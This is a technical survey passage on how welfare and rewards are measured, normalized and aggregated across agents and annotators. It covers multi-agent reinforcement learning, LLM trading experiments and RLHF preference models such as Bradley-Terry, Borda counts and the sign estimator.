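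*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes related methods in which agents take a stake in each other's future rewards or trade such stakes in a market. These methods fix an exchange rate in the same way, and so do training methods that let agents reward each other with tokens of a set value.

### Language models that trade for people

Experiments with language models often report welfare in dollars, but they differ in where the dollar values come from and whose gains they include. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which some agents order meals or hire contractors for customers and others represent the businesses. A customer's utility from a purchase is

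$$U=V\times F-P$$

where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who gets it at that price gains $11. The researchers then add up the customers' utilities.

This sum leaves out the businesses, so a $1 price cut raises it by $1 even though the restaurant loses that dollar. Customers who want expensive meals also count as having more to gain than those who want cheap ones, because the values come from prices rather than preferences.

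The factor of two can affect which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each buy ten meals that cost $10 on average. One gets seven orders right and pays $8 per meal, while the other gets eight right and pays $10. If a correct order is valued at $20, twice the average price, both agents total $60. At three times the average price, the more accurate agent would win by $140 to $130. At one and a half times, the agent that paid less would win by $25 to $20.

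GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare when the market supplied the three best matches for each request. With an ordinary keyword search, showing an agent 100 results instead of three lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The exact percentages depend on the factor of two.

Other experiments count both sides' gains. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the total surplus as the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept, and *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also uses joint surplus to evaluate buyers and sellers. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) adds up the changes in both traders' payouts. In its trading games, welfare rose when people had an AI delegate that traded for them but not when they had an AI adviser, although people preferred the adviser.

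When the total is fixed, summed payoffs don't show who benefits. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies a market with identical products in which total welfare is always 260 per period and the price only determines how much of it customers get. In a second market, where high prices also reduce the total, some groups of pricing agents destroyed 15% of the welfare available at Nash equilibrium prices, more than the 13.7% a monopoly would have destroyed. In one scenario of *PieArena* (2026), people and a language model negotiated over $200,000, and the model got about $120,600 on average. In a hiring scenario, people averaged about 28,400 points to the model's 22,700. Adding the results of the two scenarios would require an exchange rate between points and dollars.

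*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) measures joint welfare in normalized utility. Among its larger models, with one training setting, buyers lost about 90% as much as the trained sellers gained, and joint welfare barely changed. A higher learning rate produced clearer joint gains. But under range normalization, a change in price alone can look like a joint gain. If the seller's possible gains span $100 and the buyer's span $200, a $10 price rise adds 0.1 to the seller's utility and takes only 0.05 from the buyer's.

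In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. This is the sum of the prices, not of the buyers' and sellers' gains. A $65 sale might benefit the two parties by $5 or by $50, depending on what the item is worth to each.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model represented some people. The same broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. The extra $27 is a gain for the seller and an equal loss for the buyer. But people with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each across the experiment, which may have created additional gains.

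Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one of the two mixed markets and the weaker model in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 with the weaker one. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase counts toward the $4,000 at its full price, although a second snowboard was probably worth less to him.

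## Reward normalization during training

Programmers often rescale agents' rewards during training because very large or very small rewards can make learning unstable or slow. For an agent that learns alone, most rescaling methods change only how fast it learns. If a program adds up several agents' rewards or trains several agents with one network, rescaling can also change how much weight each agent's rewards get.

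### Why large rewards disrupt learning

Many agents contain a value network, a neural network that predicts the agent's return from its current situation. The learning algorithm compares each prediction with a target based on the rewards that followed, then adjusts the network to reduce the error. Larger rewards produce larger targets, errors and adjustments. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets doubles the adjustments to the output layer but quadruples those to earlier layers, because the latter depend on the error multiplied by the output layer's weights, and both double. When a network was trained separately on 57 Atari video games, the typical size of its gradients varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size suited them all.

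The Atari agents of 2015 clipped rewards, replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. This changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a ghost both become worth 1, although a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, so the agent maximises how often it scores instead of its total score. Clipping can still lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, an agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot the mothership for a large reward, but scored less in the long run than an agent with clipped rewards that shot at everything.

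Clipping can also change a social dilemma. In Coin, when an agent picks up a coin of another agent's colour, it gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, so the collective return falls by 1. With clipped rewards, the other agent loses only 1, and the collective return no longer falls.

### Pop-Art and value normalization

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as an alternative to clipping. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets, and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. To get a prediction in the original units, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ:

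$$v=\sigma\,(w\cdot h+b)+\mu$$

Here *h* is the output of the network's earlier layers, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant of the last layer.

When a new target arrives, Pop-Art first updates the mean and standard deviation to μ′ and σ′. By itself, this would change every prediction, including correct ones. Pop-Art therefore also adjusts the last layer:

$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w\qquad\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

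It adjusts the network to reduce the error only after this correction. Suppose μ = 10, σ = 5 and the last layer outputs 0.6, so the prediction is 13. If new data raise μ to 20 and σ to 10, the prediction would jump to 26 without the correction. The correction changes the last layer's output to −0.7, which keeps the prediction at 13.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested this step on a network that learned to read binary numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 appearing once every thousand examples. Without the correction, each large number spoiled the network's answers for the small ones. On Atari, Pop-Art matched or beat clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and in Ms. Pac-Man the agent learned to hunt ghosts.

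For a single agent, Pop-Art doesn't change the objective, because it changes how the network represents its predictions without changing which returns are higher. It is still used as a comparison method. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard algorithm scored 0.993 on a simple game called Catch with ordinary rewards, but only 0.002 when the rewards were a thousand times larger. With Pop-Art, it scored 0.975 with ordinary rewards and 0.996 with the larger ones. When the rewards were a thousand times smaller, both versions scored below 0.01, so Pop-Art did not help with very small rewards in this test.

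MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, includes a similar step called value normalization. It trains the value network on targets standardized with a running mean and standard deviation, then converts the predictions back to the original units before calculating advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the network predicted. Value normalization therefore affects how quickly and accurately the network learns to predict returns, but not what the agents aim for. MAPPO was designed for teams whose members all receive the same reward, so it did not need an exchange rate between agents.

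Many PPO programs also normalize the advantages. This can shift the balance between reward and randomness if the program adds a fixed bonus for random actions, a common way to encourage exploration. Dividing the advantages by ten then has the same effect on that balance as multiplying the bonus by ten.

### Return-based scaling and shared networks

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave both the rewards and the predictions in their original units and divide only the prediction errors. The divisor σ comes from

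$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{V}[R]+\mathbb{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

where *R* is the reward at a step, *G* is the return from that step on, and $\mathbb{V}$ stands for variance. The discount factor γ has a variance because the method sets it to 0 at the last step of an episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, γ is otherwise 0.9, and each step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance of the rewards is 0.25, that of γ is about 0.073, and the average squared return is about 5.9, so σ is about 0.82. If we multiply the rewards by ten, σ becomes 8.2 and the scaled errors stay the same.

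Return-based scaling uses all the data the agent has seen, while Pop-Art gives more weight to recent data. The difference matters in the game Asterix, where the score counter resets after a million points and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. After these resets, Pop-Art's scale jumped and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling remained stable.

Schaul and colleagues found that return-based scaling did not meaningfully improve a network that predicted one kind of return. They attribute this mainly to Adam, a standard training method that already divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradient. But return-based scaling greatly improved a network that made ten kinds of prediction, one for each combination of clipped or unclipped rewards and five discount factors. Adam mostly cancels a single multiplier on all the errors, but it doesn't cancel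 differences in scale between the ten predictions, so without return-based scaling the predictions with the largest errors dominate the training of the layers they share.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, found the same problem when they trained one policy to play all 57 Atari games. With unclipped rewards, its median score was 0.3% of human performance (on a scale where random play scores 0). When they gave each game its own running mean and standard deviation, the median rose to 107%. With clipping alone, the median was 60%, because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

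In a shared network, normalization can affect what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns. Suppose two games look identical to the network, but moving left earns 10 in one and moving right earns 1 in the other. The total reward is highest if the agent always moves left. If we divide each game's rewards by their standard deviation, the two games push the agent toward opposite moves with equal strength, whatever mixture of moves it uses. If the network could tell the games apart and had enough capacity for both, normalization would change only the speed of learning. The same applies when several agents in one game share a network.

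### Summing before or after normalizing

When a program trains agents on their combined reward, the programmer can add up the agents' returns and normalize the total, or normalize each agent's returns and add up the results:

$$\frac{\sum_i R_i-\mu}{\sigma}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_i\frac{R_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Normalizing rewards after summing them divides every agent's return by the same number, so the joint policy with the highest collective return is still the best. Normalizing each agent's rewards before summing them gives agent $i$ a welfare weight of $1/\sigma_i$, as variance normalization does, but here the variance depends on how the agents currently play rather than on a fixed list of options.

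Suppose agents in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, with payoffs of (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S, have settled on one agreement but still mismatch, and get nothing, in 20% of games because they explore. The table compares the two agreements when rewards are summed first and when they are normalized first. It omits the means and, for summing first, the common divisor, because neither affects which agreement ranks higher.

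| Current play | Standard deviations | Sum first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in 80% of games | 1.6, 0.4 | B 5, S 4 | B 5, S 6.25 |
| S in 80% of games | 0.8, 0.8 | B 5, S 4 | B 6.25, S 5 |

If we sum the agents' rewards before normalizing, agreement B always has the higher total. If we normalize first, whichever of B and S the agents are not playing looks better. A controller that chose the agreement with the higher normalized total and then updated its statistics could switch between the two forever, even though the game never changed.

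Weights can also drift when one agent's returns become less variable. Suppose that under a change in the joint policy, agent 1 would get one apple less and agent 2 would get one and a half more. Early in training, the standard deviations of their returns are 4 and 2, so the change adds −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 to the normalized total. Later, agent 1 masters its task and its standard deviation falls to 1, which makes each of its apples count four times as much as before. The same change now adds −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so the program rejects it.

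To keep learning stable without changing the exchange rate between agents' rewards, a programmer can divide them all by one common number, such as the standard deviation of their total. If each agent has its own network and maximises only its own return, normalizing each agent's rewards separately sets no welfare weights, because training never adds the returns together. A researcher who later sums the returns must still compute them from the unnormalized rewards.

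### Agents that learn from the total

Training on the sum can fail even when the agents' rewards are in the same units. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) studied InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. They made this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, which turned the game into a social dilemma, and trained agents on the summed rewards.

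With equal numbers of companies and investors, these agents failed to find the policies that maximised total wealth once there were more than four agents. This happened with both MAPPO and a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently. Another method, Advantage Alignment, kept total wealth high in tests with up to ten agents.

Duque and colleagues suggest that the agents trained on the sum could not tell which of their own actions had helped, but they did not test this explanation separately. It is plausible because the noise in the total grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent's return varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, and one action raises the total by 1. The standard deviation of the total is 20 with four agents and about 28 with eight, so an agent in the group of eight needs twice as many episodes as one in the group of four to detect the action's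 effect with the same confidence. Normalizing the total would not help, because it divides the effect and the noise by the same number.

The experiment shows that agents may reach a higher total when they train on something other than the sum. It is not evidence against the sum as a score, since Duque and colleagues judged every method by total wealth. The methods differed in parameter sharing as well as rewards. Under Advantage Alignment, the companies shared one set of parameters, as did the investors, but under PPO they did not. Duque and colleagues report that sharing parameters made PPO perform worse.

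Advantage Alignment depends on reward units in another way. It adds a term to each agent's own advantage, which is the other agents' advantages multiplied by a constant and by the agent's own accumulated past advantages. If every reward in the game becomes ten times larger, the agent's own advantage becomes ten times larger and the added term a hundred times larger. The others' gains then have ten times as much influence relative to the agent's own, unless the programmer normalizes the advantages or adjusts the constant.

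### Incentives that agents give each other

Fixed constants cause similar problems in peer incentive methods, in which agents reward or penalize one another during training. Altmann and colleagues compared three such methods with their own, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), while changing the reward scale.

In MATE, the agents exchange tokens of a fixed value *x*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player an extra 2*x*, and a lone defector loses *x* to the cooperator. With the earlier payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, cooperation is always a best response if *x* is at least 1, the value Altmann and colleagues used. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises this minimum to 10. If *x* stays at 1, a player facing a cooperator gets −8 by cooperating and −1 by defecting, so it defects.

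LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents) learns how much reward to give the other agents, up to a fixed limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit was 3, which can outweigh the original gain of 1 from defecting but not a gain of 10.

Inequity aversion penalizes differences between the agents' rewards. With the coefficients in this experiment, a lone defector gets −0.15, which is still better than the −1 from mutual cooperation, so the method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with the original payoffs. Its penalties grow in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by the same factor doesn't change the incentives in that game, and the failure there is due to badly chosen coefficients.

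DRIVE calculates the size of each reward transfer from the agents' own rewards during training. An agent that has done at least as well as its value network predicted sends the value of its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that value from its own average reward in the current training epoch (a batch of ten episodes) and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

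Suppose a defector gets 0 while the other player cooperates and averages −3. The difference is −3, so DRIVE swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Mutual cooperation still gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

The full swap requires repeated exploitation. If the cooperator's average is still −1 from earlier mutual cooperation, the first defection leaves the defector with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. A defector can also escape the penalty by not reporting its reward, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge.

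They prove that cooperation remains the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every reward *r* becomes *cr* + *b*, where *c* is positive and all agents share the same *c* and *b* within an epoch. *b* cancels from each difference, so the payments scale by *c* along with the payoffs. A second theorem extends the invariance to sequential social dilemmas when the program normalizes each agent's returns in every epoch, which removes *c* and *b* from the learning updates. The proof assumes that *b* contributes equally to the return at every step, although its contribution shrinks near the end of an episode because fewer rewards remain.

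The experiments used four schedules, each over 4,000 epochs. Altmann and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times.

| Schedule | Multiplier at epoch *m* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 + 0.001*m* | 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | $e^{-0.001m}$ | 1 to 0.02 |
| Stepwise increase | 10, plus 1 every 1,000 epochs | 10 to 14 |
| Damped cosine | (1 − *m*/4000) cos²(0.002*m*) | Between 1 and 0, with shrinking peaks |

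Only the damped cosine added a constant (0.001) as well as changing the scale, so the experiments mainly tested changes of scale. Altmann and colleagues measured cooperation by behaviour in the other games, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coin, they used the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour, and in Harvest, they used how late in the episode agents were still picking apples.

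| Environment | Constant rewards | Changing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | DRIVE competitive with the other methods | DRIVE kept cooperating; MATE and LIO declined |
| Coin, 2 agents | DRIVE and MATE highest | DRIVE held up; MATE and LIO declined |
| Coin, 4 agents | DRIVE slightly ahead of MATE | DRIVE and LIO held up; MATE declined |
| Harvest, 12 agents | MATE slightly ahead of DRIVE | DRIVE held up; MATE did so only under the linear increase; LIO declined |

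Cooperation under DRIVE dipped with the damped cosine when the multiplier came close to zero and nearly erased the differences between payoffs, but it soon recovered. MATE sometimes did worse than agents with no incentive scheme, and inequity aversion never did better than those agents in either version of Coin.

The token threshold explains why MATE failed when rewards grew, but not why it also declined under exponential decay. Smaller payoffs lower the threshold, so a token of 1 should have been more than enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also hard to explain LIO's success with four agents in Coin by its payment limit alone, since the limit was the same with two.

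Because the schedules changed all the agents' rewards in the same way, the experiments did not test what happens when agents' rewards are in different units. DRIVE subtracts one agent's reward from another's, so the rewards need a common unit and a common zero point.

Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets an extra 3 in every round, regardless of what either player does. The bonus doesn't affect either player's incentives in the original game, but it changes player 1's incentives under DRIVE. With the bonus, steady mutual cooperation gives player 1 a reward of 2 and player 2 a reward of −1. Both players report their rewards, and the two payments leave player 1 with 2 − 3 − 3 = −4. If player 1 repeatedly exploits player 2 instead, its reward of 3 falls by 6 to −3. Player 1 therefore prefers to defect, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

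Tripling player 1's rewards without adding a bonus does less damage. Mutual cooperation is still the only equilibrium. But after the payments, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −5, because DRIVE treats player 1's larger recorded losses as a sign that player 2 is better off.

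## Rewards inferred from behaviour and human feedback

Normalizing rewards or multiplying gains requires knowing each agent's rewards. When a system serves people, nobody has written those rewards down, so a program has to infer them from people's behaviour or stated preferences. Many reward functions usually fit such data equally well, no matter how much of it there is, and the joint policy with the highest total can depend on which of them the program uses.

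### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Some of the earliest algorithms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assume that the agent acts optimally. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask what a program could learn from unlimited amounts of this and other kinds of data. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart.

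Like a change of scale, potential shaping leaves an agent's optimal policy unchanged. This transformation, which Ng and others described in 1999, assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an endless episode, all the added terms cancel except one, so the discounted return changes by −Φ($s_0$), where $s_0$ is the starting state. Because this change is the same for every policy, shaping one agent's rewards doesn't affect which joint policy has the highest total discounted return.

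Potential-based shaping can change an undiscounted total. Suppose an agent in Clean Up starts at the river, which has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9. Each step at the river changes the agent's reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and leaving subtracts 10 once. With discounting, staying forever lowers the return by 10, the same as leaving at once. But over the first 100 steps, the undiscounted return falls by 100 if the agent stays to clean and by only 10 if it leaves at once. A researcher who scored the group with these shaped rewards would penalize cleaning by an extra 90, although they explain the agent's behaviour as well as the original rewards do.

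Rewards that differ by more than scaling and shaping can also produce the same optimal behaviour. Suppose one agent always chooses A from the options A, B and C, and another always chooses C. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the first agent's choices, and so do rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. The second agent's rewards could be 0, 0.9 and 1, or 0, 0.1 and 1. If a planner must pick one option for both agents, B's total is 1.8 if both value it at 0.9 and 0.2 if both value it at 0.1, while A and C each total 1. Range normalization can't settle which total for B is correct, because all these rewards already run from 0 to 1.

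Any of these reward functions is enough to reproduce one agent's best policy in the same environment. The differences between them matter when a planner adds up several agents' rewards, because the option with the highest total may not be any agent's favourite.

Choices between gambles reveal more, because they would show whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to each agent. Skalse and colleagues show that an agent's preferences among all gambles over courses of events determine its rewards except for a positive multiplier, shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards for events that can never happen. A planner needs each agent's multiplier to sum rewards across agents, so even these preferences are not enough.

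A planner may also want to use the inferred rewards in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for heads and 0 for tails give the same expected reward as 0 for heads and 2 for tails, so the agent behaves the same way under both. If the action always leads to heads in the new environment, its reward is 2 under the first set of rewards and 0 under the second.

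### Noise as a hidden unit

People don't always choose the option they prefer, and their mistakes can carry information about how much they care. A common model assumes that an agent chooses option *a* with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta r(a')}}$$

where *r* is the reward and β, called the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. In tasks with several steps, the advantage of an action takes the place of its reward.

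If β is known, the choice probabilities determine the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore give more information than perfect ones, which show only which option is better. If β is unknown, the choices determine only the product β*r*, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves every probability the same.

Suppose that, on a common scale, annotator 1 prefers x to y by one unit and annotator 2 prefers y to x by two. Annotator 1 is careful (β = 2) and chooses x 88% of the time. Annotator 2 is in a hurry (β = 0.5) and chooses y 73% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 for both infers that x is better by two units for annotator 1 and y is better by one unit for annotator 2, so it wrongly concludes that x has the higher total.

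Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, makes this assumption. People compare pairs of responses, a program fits a reward model to their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula,

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

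which is the previous formula with two options and β = 1. A utility difference of 1 then means that the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time. This unit resembles the just-noticeable difference, and it has the same weakness, since someone who chooses consistently doesn't necessarily care more.

Even a single annotator's choices can fail to show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the corrected response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the corrections as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum also note that most datasets compare any two responses only once, which isn't enough to show how often an annotator would pick each.

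### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

RLHF programs typically pool comparisons from many annotators without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. For a response, it is the average probability of winning a comparison, if the data cover all pairs equally.

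We can see why from the condition for the best fit. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and $\hat u$ the fitted utility. The fit cannot improve any further when, for every response *a*,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the expected number of rivals that *a* beats under the model, and the right side is the average number that *a* beats in the data. A response with a higher fitted utility has a higher expected number of wins, so it must also have won more often in the data.

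Suppose ten annotators always choose the response they prefer. From best to worst, six rank the responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. The table gives each annotator's utilities in comparable units, the totals, and the result of fitting the model with C's utility set to 0.

| Response | Each of the six | Each of the four | Total utility | Average win rate | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
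| A | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The model ranks B first, although A has six times B's total utility and beats B by 60% to 40%. B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking can be wrong even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility.

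If the six annotators' utilities were a hundred times smaller, B would have the higher total, 4.06 to 0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. So no method that uses only these comparisons could give the right ranking in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general impossibility result of this kind.

They also show that a response's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's own ranking. An annotator's favourite response is near the top percentile whether it is worth 10 or 10,000 to them. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information makes 80% of students worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each, it is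 worth 3.2 units on average, but the chatbot learns to leave it out.

If annotators could report numerical utilities on a common scale, a model fitted directly to those utilities would recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think this would always be better, because a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons can also rank responses by average utility under some conditions, for example if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every response. The Pell Grant example violates these conditions because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of response.

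Annotators can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If the six annotators in the table claim to prefer C to B, the win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so their favourite, A, wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4% in one version of their model, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The range shows that people disagree about a response, but it does not show whether those who dislike it would lose more than the others would gain.

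Another option is to record who made each comparison, as Zhong and colleagues do before applying Nash welfare. In their example, two equal groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders. Every pooled comparison is then a tie, so a model fitted without the group labels cannot identify B as the compromise.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the order of average utilities from pooled data. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using the average as a measure of social welfare. To illustrate the problem, they use a choice between a default and a new option that has a utility of 1 for 70% of users and −*M* for the rest.

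The users who gain choose the new option 73% of the time. With *M* = 3, the average utility is −0.2, but the new option wins 52.6% of all comparisons, so the fitted utility is slightly positive (0.10). With *M* = 100, the average is −29.3, but the new option still wins 51.2% of comparisons and the fitted utility is 0.05. Once the losing users nearly always choose the default, a larger loss barely changes the data.

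Aouad and colleagues show that, for linear utilities and normally distributed data, the standard method takes a weighted average of users' preferences, with each user's weight proportional to the average variance of that user's choices. People who are nearly indifferent therefore get the most weight per unit of utility. The formula implies that as a user's preferences grow stronger, the weight shrinks about as fast as the utilities grow, so the user's influence levels off instead of disappearing. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that the method ignores users with extremely strong preferences.

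The sign estimator changes how training measures errors by choosing the utility function that correctly predicts the most choices, whereas the standard method penalizes wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its ranking matches the majority preference on each pair whenever the majorities don't form a cycle. In the example with ten annotators, ranking A above B and B above C predicts 73% of choices correctly, compared with 67% for ranking B first, so the sign estimator restores A to first place.

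It doesn't help in the example with the new option, though, because the new option wins a majority of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues guarantee the right order only if users' departures from the average are symmetric, so that for every group that likes an option more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. The majority and the average then favour the same option. The departures in the example aren't symmetric, because a large group gains a little and a small group loses a lot.

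Whether users' values are symmetric depends on how their units compare. Suppose three users value a change at 3, 1 and −1. These values are symmetric around their average of 1, and two of the three users favour the change. If the third user's value is understated by a factor of ten, the true values are 3, 1 and −10, which average −2 and are not symmetric. The choices are the same in both cases if the third user's noise also grows tenfold.

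For their main test, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people based on interviews with real Americans. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other in about 44,000 pairs. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method disagreed with the average utilities on about 12% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on about 8%, even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into groups and fits a separate model for each group.

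The average in this test also relies on a common unit. The researchers inferred each simulated person's utilities from the choice probabilities, using the same amount of noise for everyone, so a person with more extreme probabilities counted as having more at stake. The results show that the sign estimator comes closer to this average, but they don't show that the average measures welfare.

### Asking how much a response is worth

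Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should collect different data instead of trying to learn more from comparisons. Suppose one chatbot gives better medical advice and another writes better birthday messages. Two developers could agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons could select the right chatbot for both developers.

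Five annotators together made more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. They reported that this took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. On new pairs, a model trained on these amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on comparisons alone.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the payment amounts. In a simple test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which they preferred overall. The new version selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

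In a more realistic test, the new version and DPO produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted responses by how much annotators would pay, the new version led by 56.7% to 52.8%, which means it got more of the valuable responses right. On questions of style, DPO led by 66.7% to 55.6%.

Whitfill and Slocum say they do not need to compare people's utilities because they want to satisfy only one preference, the developer's. They assume an extra dollar is always worth the same, and they use stated amounts that nobody paid. But five annotators supplied the amounts, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. This variance normalization removes any real difference in how much the annotators care, along with differences in wealth.

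The researchers justify the division with a theorem that multiplying all of one reward function's values by the same positive number preserves the ranking of models. The theorem does not cover using a different number for each annotator. Suppose one annotator judges medical prompts and offers amounts with a standard deviation of $10, while another judges birthday messages and has a standard deviation of $1. After the division, a $10 medical correction counts the same as a $1 improvement to a birthday message, so the data lose the information the researchers wanted. This is less of a problem if all the annotators judge similar mixtures of prompts.

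### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues want one policy to serve several people. A program has already inferred each person's rewards, but only up to a scale and zero point that may differ between people. They ask what share of all possible policies each person likes less than the chosen one, instead of adding the rewards.

To measure that share, they represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy leads to each combination of state and action. The points for all policies form the occupancy polytope. A person's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the person's reward for that combination, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat slice through the polytope. A policy's rank is the share of the polytope's volume on the worse side of its slice. Rescaling the person's rewards doesn't move the slice, so the rank stays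 the same.

Suppose there is one state with three actions, worth 1, *b* and 0 to a person. The polytope is a triangle, and the policy that always takes the middle action has a rank of exactly *b*. Its rank is 0.9 if the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, but 0.1 if they are 1, 0.1 and 0. An ordinary ranking of the three actions would put the middle one halfway whatever *b* was. Ranking by volume reflects how strongly each person prefers one action to another, relative to their other preferences, because the polytope includes policies that randomize. Computing these ranks requires that information, so observing only each person's optimal behaviour would not be enough.

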